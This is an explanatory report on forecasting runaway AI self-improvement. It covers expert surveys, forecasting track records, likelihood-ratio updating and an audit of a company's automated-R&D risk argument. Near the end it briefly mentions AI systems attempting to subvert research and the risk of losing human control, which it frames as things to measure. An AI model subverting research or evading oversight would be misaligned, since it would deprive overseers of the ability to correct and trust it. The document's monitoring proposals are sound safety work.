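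Even if Claude led 100% of the work, the work wouldn't be fully automated, because people still supervise what Claude leads. None of the work was fully autonomous by August, so there is no trend in full autonomy to extrapolate. Claude could soon lead nearly all the work and then remain at that stage for years if people still had to approve its results or choose its goals.

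## Asking experts and forecasters

Trends alone can't show how capable AI must be to automate research. One response is to ask well-informed people for their probabilities, a method forecasters call elicitation. People can consider things no benchmark measures, but the value of their answers depends on the question, the procedure and what they know.

### How to run an elicitation

The organisers first need a question that someone can settle. A usable question specifies a measure, a level, a date and someone to judge the result. "Is AI close to improving itself?" is too vague, because people could still be arguing about the answer in 2030.

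Each participant then answers alone, because hearing a confident colleague's estimate can sway the others. Next, participants read one another's reasons, preferably without names, and revise their answers if they want to. This shares information that only a few of them had. They don't have to agree at the end, and the remaining disagreements are often worth studying.

The organisers then pool the answers, and the method matters when the answers differ widely. Suppose five people give probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 80%. The mean is 23%, mostly because of the 80% answer. The median is 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds, another common choice, gives 12%.

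Once the answer is known, the organisers score the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 10% and 0.30 by saying 0%, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Scores over many questions also show a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But runaway self-improvement would happen at most once, so assessors have to judge forecasters by their record on other questions.

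### METR's pilot on faster research

The most relevant survey is a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods. It included 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The main question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. That would mean averaging three years' worth of the earlier growth every year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would have to grow about 730-fold a year.

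The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so such a result would remove most of the disagreement between the two groups. The experts' median barely changed, perhaps because they already expected AI to reach that level, although a median can also stay the same when individuals change their answers in opposite directions.

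Both groups would have learned little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. The experts thought threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

The two groups were further apart on what faster research would do to the world. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median expert gave a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave one below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Most experts took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to dampen the effects.

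The medians are sensitive to who took part, because there were only 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. The question may also be hard to settle, because it relies on an imagined panel of experts to judge how much better one model is than another by comparing the two models' economic value.

### What 25 AI researchers expected

Interviews can show why people disagree, though they can't produce a score. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve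 itself recursively.

Participants at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

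The sample probably overstates how worried the field is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been the most interested. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. The split between companies and universities is harder to explain by recruitment alone, but it is based on very few people.

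### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a larger group repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

The fourth survey, in late 2025, covered AI research and development. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, its organisers designed it to study the idea that AI-driven improvements could cause an explosion in capabilities. The highlighted questions address this only indirectly, by asking about a hard programming benchmark, the hiring of junior staff, company valuations and data centres. For example, the median expert expected companies to keep hiring few junior staff until 2040, but a weak economy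 could also cause this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes forecasts of METR's time horizon that the panel made in April and May 2026. The best model's 80% horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. That is about double what the ratio between Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons would have predicted, so year-long tasks at 80% success are one doubling closer than that ratio implies.

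The experts' long-term forecast is hard to reconcile with their short-term one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December takes about 1.2 doublings in eight months. But the median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, which is another 1.2 doublings in three years or more. It seems more likely that the experts extrapolated for the short-term question and relied on a general sense of AI's limits for the long-term one, though many may have expected a sharp slowdown. They might have made a better forecast if they had been shown both answers side by side.

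### When the question changes the answer

The same panel shows how a small difference in wording can matter. In one question, panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress (slow, moderate and rapid) at the end of 2030. The report then presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. The blogger titotal explains the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

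Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Depending on how they read the question, a careful forecaster could answer 20% (the probability of rapid progress), 24% (the average share of panelists choosing "rapid"), or 10% (the most likely share). The institute corrected the report's wording, but it couldn't determine from that what each respondent had meant.

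Differing definitions cause similar trouble. Field and colleagues told their participants that an intelligence explosion meant exponential growth in AI capabilities that sustained itself without people. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time. Exponential growth never does that, so the same future could count as an intelligence explosion under the first definition but not the second.

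### The record so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts alone and then exchanged arguments in teams. Both groups underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025.

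Later forecasts have also often underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit that in August, even under their most aggressive model, the speed-up that METR's findings imply had less than a 4% chance.

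| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard programming problems: 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 (median expert) | Late 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026: 5% | Summer 2026 | Solved in September |
| AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 (Ryan Greenblatt) | For 2026 | About 1.7, if METR's central estimates are right |
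| AI speeds up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026: under 4% (AI Futures Project) | August 2026 | The same |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The new model, GPT-5.2, solved five of the 15 problems, but a commenter on the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

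### What the misses show

Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting. Several surprises are stronger evidence, but not as strong as their number suggests. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that they all come from one large error, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. Someone who underestimated AI progress in 2022 would have made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, programming and general knowledge at once.

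The usual method of superforecasting may also work poorly for AI. It starts from a base rate and adjusts only slightly for the present case, which works well for elections and wars because they have long histories. In AI, people who reasoned from a general idea, such as that AI improves steadily with more computing power, have recently made better forecasts.

Some forecasts have also predicted progress too early. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Amodei also predicted too early a date for AI writing nearly all code. Forecasters who respond to the misses of 2026 by predicting faster progress in every case could easily overshoot.

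Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 is the most relevant miss, because it was about AI's effect on research. Greenblatt seems to have assumed that this effect would grow slowly. *My picture of the present in AI* gives Greenblatt's estimates of how much AI was speeding up research engineering, about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by spring at OpenAI and Anthropic. If researchers' work as a whole sped up by as much, overall progress would have been 1.14 and then 1.20 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. The forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 therefore allowed for little growth after the spring. By October, METR's estimates implied an uplift of about four.

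The size of Greenblatt's error depends on whether METR is right. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, as Toby Ord thinks, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt doesn't use this defence and, according to Rodriguez, admits to having been seriously wrong.

None of these forecasts was about whether the self-improvement loop would sustain itself. A forecaster who underestimated how much AI would help with research in 2026 could still be right that the rising difficulty of research will eventually outweigh that help. The forecasters' record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress in 2027, but it is much weaker evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating after that.

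### Forecasts by individuals

The most widely quoted forecast is from Jack Clark of Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that he sees a 60% chance of an AI "capable of creating its own successor with no human involvement" by the end of 2028. According to Rodriguez, Buck Shlegeris said after METR's report that AI companies had about a one in three chance of building superintelligence within the next year.

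The AI Futures Project's forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates are usually the earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting.

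| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI able to create its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Shlegeris | AI companies build superintelligence | About one in three within a year of November 2026 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
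| Median expert on the institute's panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, probably by 2050 | None stated |

Averaging the numbers in this table would not be meaningful, because they are probabilities of different events. Clark's figure works out at about 31% a year if the chance is constant from mid-2026, which is close to Shlegeris's one in three. But Clark is forecasting an ability to build the next model, which might take years to lead to superintelligence. Two people could give these forecasts and disagree completely about what happens after AI automates research.

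Other statements are extrapolations rather than probabilities. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Using reasoning similar to Greenblatt's, Cotra puts the uplift needed to double overall progress at four to nine. Because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, Cotra guesses that the uplift needed by now is about ten. The extrapolation assumes that this growth compounds. Readers can question each step, which makes the argument more useful than a bare percentage, but they shouldn't treat the result as Cotra's own forecast.

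Readers can still compare forecasts of different events when one event is harder to reach than the other. The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI would come by 2039 if it came this century, or about 20% overall. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that something at least as demanding would come before 2028. The panel's definition of AGI also requires it to be affordable and win a vote, and the panel answered six months before METR's report. But these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than a decade, so the two groups disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

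### Who is in a position to know

Company staff see unreleased models and the results of internal experiments, but they also own shares, compete for investment and work among people who believe in what they are building. In interviews by Field and colleagues, one participant said that people inside the companies had repeatedly watched sceptics' arguments turn out to be wrong. Others noted that strong believers are more likely to join such companies, and that the companies gain from exaggerating.

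Academics have less to gain from a boom, but they face pressures of their own. One participant said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Academics also know less about the newest systems, and this may get worse. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep to themselves any models that could automate AI research.

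People without a company's data have to decide how far to trust those who have it. Thezvi argues that METR's findings shouldn't have surprised anyone, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their own progress. It was reasonable to discount those claims, since the companies had an interest in making them. METR's investigation leaves less reason to doubt them, although METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who found that the public report "is missing too much."

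The people alarmed in November 2026 drew on fewer sources than their number suggests. The AI Futures Project calls METR's report the biggest single influence on its new forecast. The report also changed Greenblatt's views, and Cotra's argument is based on it. Cotra works at METR, though not on that project, and thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments. Mother Jones reports that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who sees a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months.

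This limits what their agreement adds, though it doesn't make any of them wrong. If *n* forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their forecasts is about as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. If METR's central estimate were too high, most of the November forecasts would be too early.

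A forecaster who uses different data can therefore add more than another who agrees with the rest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* relies on figures from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI, which show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend suggests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts such as *AI 2027* implied. The figures come from Anthropic's competitors, so they don't contradict METR's findings, but they are a good reason to doubt that the whole industry is following the steepest trend.

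### Prediction markets and AI forecasters

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests traders think the event is about 30% likely. Traders profit from being right, and prices update within minutes, so markets are useful for questions like whether a company will release a model by March.

Prediction markets are much less useful for forecasting runaway self-improvement. Traders need an outcome that everyone will recognise, and they may spend more effort exploiting the wording of a contract than studying the event. Few want to tie up money for years. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe has little reason to buy a contract that pays out afterwards, so the price could stay low even if many people were worried.

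AI systems have recently become very good at ordinary forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so pooling a few good forecasters works better than pooling many poor ones.

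Forecasters underestimated this progress too. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI had probably matched them by July. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind.

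An assessor could now ask an AI forecaster for the probability of a self-sustaining loop and get an answer in minutes. There are several reasons not to trust it as much as its record suggests:

- **Time range.** Contest questions usually resolve within months. Even superforecasters get worse with distance. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that they could predict events 300 days away about as well as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away.
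- **Conditions.** Many of the most useful questions begin with "if", such as how fast research would go if AI could do month-long projects. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.
- **Subject.** AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress along with the people they now match. Telling them to assume that progress will be fast doesn't fix this. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the AI just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow.

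The institute is trying to measure the second problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can replay the same position many times and change one decision. Developers similarly improve their forecasting systems by hiding everything after a certain date and asking the AI to predict what happened next. Neither method can make up for the lack of earlier cases of self-improvement.

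## Combining the evidence and stating how sure one is

Most methods for judging how close AI is to runaway self-improvement don't produce a probability. Asking people for their estimates does, but their answers differ widely and there are no earlier cases to check them against. An assessor therefore has to decide how much each test score, survey and trend should change an estimate, and how high the estimate has to be before someone acts on it.

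### How much a finding should move an estimate

The usual measure of a finding's strength is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the finding if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the finding is uninformative, and a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis. To update the starting probability, one converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

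As an example with invented numbers, suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that a self-sustaining loop will begin at some AI company within two years. The assessor then learns three things.

| Finding | Probability if the loop is near | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's models are improving twice as fast as before | 60% | 20% | 3 |
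| Its staff report that AI makes them much more productive | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| A well-known forecaster moves a predicted date forward | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |

If the findings are independent, their ratios multiply to 5.4, so the odds become 5.4 to 9, a probability of 37.5%. But the staff may be reporting the same speed-up that the company's test scores show, and the forecaster may have changed the date after reading about the speed-up. In that case only the ratio of 3 counts, so the odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

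Most real cases fall between these two. The assessor should ask how surprising each finding would be to someone who already knew the others. Once the speed-up is known, the staff reports' ratio might drop from 1.5 to 1.2 and the forecaster's from 1.2 to 1.1, which gives a probability of 31%.

The starting probability matters even more. The same three findings, treated as independent, would move one person from 2% to 10% and another from 30% to 70%. There is no base rate to set the starting probability, so two careful people can agree about every piece of evidence and still reach very different estimates. It would help if forecasters published their likelihood ratios along with their conclusions, so that readers could apply them to their own starting probabilities.

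### Findings that share a source

One way to look for overlap is to imagine a specific error and list every finding it would make wrong. If Anthropic's internal capability index overstated the company's recent progress, Anthropic's estimates of its speed-up would be too high. METR's would be too, because it measured the speed-up with that index, according to The Indian Express. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, the error affects the company's surveys, the polls that METR saw, and the AI Futures Project's forecast, which takes its growth rate for uplift mainly from those staff.

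Two measures can also share a weakness without sharing any data. *METR Time Horizons* raises the concern that the faster growth in time horizons might come from METR's choice of tasks, and checks this against Epoch AI's index, which sped up at about the same time. That agreement is good evidence against a fault peculiar to METR's tasks, but much weaker evidence against one that both measures could have, such as relying on programming and mathematics.

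Some forecasts only extend an existing trend, so they add almost no information for anyone who already knows that trend. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia predicted that AI agents would reliably complete tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028, and a full year by 2034. They got these dates by extending METR's seven-month doubling time, according to the online essay *measuring is not enough anymore*. The essay also suggests that METR's chart may have attracted more venture funding to AI. If so, the chart may be helping to sustain the trend it shows, because the money buys chips.

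Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they draw on the same information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, counts investment as a useful signal because investors are risking their own money. That is reasonable, but less so when the investors got their view from a chart the assessor has already counted. The review also describes expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and argues that the signal is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Their procedures differ, but the experts, traders and modellers all hear about the same new AI systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be.

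Noisy evidence can still be valuable if it comes from an independent source. METR's *Notes* describe attempts to look for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. These records have other problems, but they don't depend on what one company's staff believe or how it scores its models.

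### Acting before one is confident

Whether to act depends on the probability *p* that the danger is real and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose responding to a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real one does 20. The expected harm is then 20*p* from doing nothing and 1 − *p* from acting. These are equal when *p* is 1/21, or 4.8%, so acting is worthwhile above about 5%.

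In the invented example, the assessor ended at 25% or 37.5%, depending on whether the findings were independent. Both are far above the 5% threshold, so the assessor can act without settling whether they were. If a missed alarm were only twice as bad as a false one, the threshold would be 33%, which lies between the two estimates, and it would be worth working out how much the findings overlapped.

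Each response has its own probability threshold. Keeping a log of everything AI agents do inside a company is cheap, so it makes sense at a low probability, while halting development is expensive and needs a higher one. The threshold also rises if the response might not fully work. For example, a precaution that prevented only half the harm would reduce the cost ratio from 20 to 10 and raise the threshold to about 9%.

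Governments already plan for other dangers without first agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues give the example of defence planners preparing for a conflict over Taiwan. They suggest that safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, while policies for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs.

#### The costs are disputed too

The cost ratio of 20 depends on how likely runaway self-improvement is to end in disaster, and people disagree about that. Suppose one person puts the chance at one in ten and gets a ratio of 20. Someone who puts it at one in 200 but agrees about everything else would get a ratio of 1, which raises the threshold to 50%.

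Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by at least this much. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Harford also describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. The difference in periods can hardly explain the gap, especially since Hubinger's event is more extreme.

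Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues against trusting such numbers at all. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe. They want people to examine how a disaster would happen and the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the sensible remedies are less sweeping than either side expects.

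This is a good objection to choosing a ratio of harms and treating the result as a fact, especially when the imagined loss is enormous. If a missed alarm is 1,000 times as harmful as a false one, the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.1%. Nobody can estimate the probability of runaway self-improvement that precisely, so the formula would recommend acting whatever the evidence showed. The formula is still useful with more moderate ratios, because it shows whether two people disagree about the probability, the harm or the drawbacks of the remedy.

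False alarms also reduce trust. An organisation that raised a public alarm whenever the probability reached 5% would be wrong about 19 times in 20. If a tenth of its audience stopped listening after each false alarm, only about 14% would still be listening after 19 of them. An assessor should include this loss of trust in the harm of a false alarm. If it made false alarms four times as harmful, a missed warning would be 5 times as harmful as a false alarm instead of 20 times, and the threshold would rise to 17%. Harford also mentions that attention to AI distracts people from dangers like nuclear war and pandemics.

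False alarms damage trust mostly when the warning is public. If a company tightens its security because it sees a 5% chance of runaway self-improvement, and that doesn't happen, it has wasted some money, but few people outside the company will trust it less.

### Auditing a real argument

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Simplified a little, the argument went like this:

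1. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, can't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research gives an early indication of what AI can do in other fields, such as robotics, energy and cyberwarfare, so the model can't automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

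Anthropic's tests gave only weak support for the claim about entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard programming problems on average, and it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in an internal set of machine-learning problems. On another internal set, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so this result didn't rule out equivalence, but it didn't establish it either.

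The argument therefore relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of improvements to the software around it, Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none thought so. They said the model couldn't manage itself through ambiguous week-long tasks and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

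METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found the evidence inadequate to support the report's conclusion. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing from it.

#### Where the inference failed

The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as fifteen who thought it was 1%. Such answers can support the claim that the model probably couldn't do the job, but Anthropic needed them to support the claim that the risk was very low.

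Even those answers were less unanimous than they seemed. Five of the 16 people had initially chosen a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again, and according to METR, Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no in its original report. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, so the follow-up could only make the result less worrying. The wording may also have pushed answers in that direction, since the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

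Even if the survey had been perfect, the conclusion wouldn't have followed from the second step, because AI can speed up research dramatically before it automates all of it. In METR's example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the overall direction. That company hasn't fully automated its research, but it might still be progressing far too fast for its safeguards. Anthropic's only direct evidence on this point was that progress had been relatively steady for about a year, and it had low confidence in that. This gap seems the more serious of the two failures, because a more careful survey wouldn't have fixed it.

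METR thought the third step was probably correct, but wanted an explicit argument for it. For example, research might be easier to automate in a field with cheap, fast experiments than in one where people have to build and test hardware, but Anthropic would have had to show this.

#### What would have repaired it

METR proposes simple changes to the survey, such as letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also proposes surveying more people, using neutral wording, and recording how long each person had used the model and in what form. An invented example shows how much the finer scale could help. Suppose the probability that the model could do the job is 20% before the survey, and that staff would give a reassuring set of answers 95% of the time if it couldn't. If they would also give reassuring answers half the time when it could, as seems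 possible with such a broad lowest option, a reassuring result lowers the probability only to 12%. If the finer scale reduced that half to 5%, the same result would lower the probability to about 1%.

To close the gap about acceleration, METR suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency over time, along with spending on the various inputs to research. Anthropic could also have made more use of its staff's productivity estimates from the same survey. These gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for converting uplift into overall progress, a twofold uplift makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, and the highest answer, an eightfold uplift, makes it 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic could then have argued that a doubling of progress was unlikely, although one staff member's estimate implied it. This conclusion would have been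 weaker, but it would have addressed whether progress was accelerating.

METR did accept the conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. That is a reasonable basis for a judgement in May, but a company deciding in February whether to release the model could not have used evidence from after the release. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original report alone.

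### What to keep measuring

Better arguments will need better data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies and others could track. Several would help with the quantities that economic models of self-improvement need:

- **Researchers' time.** Software could record how people divide their days between coding, checking AI's work and choosing experiments. This would show what people do with the time AI saves, though companies would have to protect their staff's privacy.
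- **Computing efficiency.** Regular figures on how fast the computing power needed for a fixed score is falling would improve estimates of the returns to research.
- **Use of computing power.** A growing share spent on running AI inside the company would suggest that AI was doing more of the research.
- **People, AI and both together.** In a trial, some teams would consist only of people, some only of AI, and some of both. If mixed teams stopped doing better than AI alone, people would no longer be adding much on those tasks.

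Each of these measures can mislead when used alone. Another proposed measure, the share of research spending that goes to computing, can rise without any increase in automation. If a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff, the share is 75%. If chip prices then rise by half and nothing else changes, the share becomes 82%.

The remaining question is whether people can keep up. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They suggest counting defects in AI's work by how closely people had reviewed it, recording attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and listing what AI may do without approval. These measures are most informative together. A company might reasonably give AI a larger part in major decisions if the AI's error rate were falling, but doing so while errors were rising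 would be a reason for serious concern.

Some of this information is too sensitive to publish. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps release industry-wide totals, while outside researchers use public sources to estimate staff numbers and computing use. Sarma and colleagues add that yearly assessments will be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. They also expect companies to be reluctant to report on their own automation unless their competitors report too.

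The lack of settled ways to measure risk may be a more basic problem than missing data. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a standard claim to check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Until there are, Cotra argues, companies should let others examine the evidence behind their judgements. The February review supports this view, since METR could identify the flaw in the survey's scale only because Anthropic had shared the questions. METR has since proposed its own way to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

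### Choosing the observations in advance

A finding can raise an estimate only if its absence would lower it. In the invented example, a doubling in the pace of progress was 60% likely if a self-sustaining loop was near and 20% likely otherwise. Seeing the doubling raises the probability that a loop is near from 10% to 25%, and not seeing it lowers the probability to about 5%. The chance of seeing it is 24%, so the weighted average of the two results is the original 10%. Someone who plans to become more worried if progress speeds up, but no less worried if it doesn't, is making an arithmetic mistake. A sceptic who plans to update only when progress is disappointing is making the same mistake.

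This mistake is easy to make in hindsight, because nearly any result can be made to seem expected. Fixing a measure and a deadline beforehand, as Tetlock recommends, makes the mistake harder to make. Harford notes that this works badly for human extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecast. Tetlock's project therefore also covers smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, because people can observe them and they may be informative about larger ones. Forecasters can similarly make predictions about steps on the way to a self-sustaining loop.

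A threshold like this needs careful wording. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners rethink any assumption of slow progress once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research but did large parts of more than 90% of it. Anthropic had therefore passed the 50% mark if "substantially automated" means that AI does large parts of the work, but not if it means that AI leads it.

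In December 2026, an assessor might write a list like the one below and check it a year later. The probabilities are again invented, and every row starts from 10%.

| Observation by December 2027 | Likely if a loop is near | Likely if it isn't | Estimate if seen | Estimate if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record on Epoch AI's index rises by at least 28 points in a year | 80% | 25% | 26% | 3% |
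| A leading company reports that AI does a tenth of its research with little or no human involvement | 70% | 20% | 28% | 4% |
| Anthropic's staff report a twentyfold uplift | 90% | 75% | 12% | 4% |
| In an experiment, doubling AI's research effort on the same chips adds less than 10% to progress | 10% | 50% | 2% | 17% |

Staff reports barely raise the estimate, because they would probably keep growing whether or not runaway self-improvement is close. The experiment could lower the estimate a great deal, which is a reason to run it. An assessor can't just multiply the rows together, because a single very good model could produce several of these results at once.

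The list should also specify what to conclude if a company stops publishing a figure, and which version of an index counts, because Epoch AI changed its method in November 2026. A surprise that isn't on the list still counts as evidence, but the assessor should say that they chose its likelihood ratio after seeing the result.

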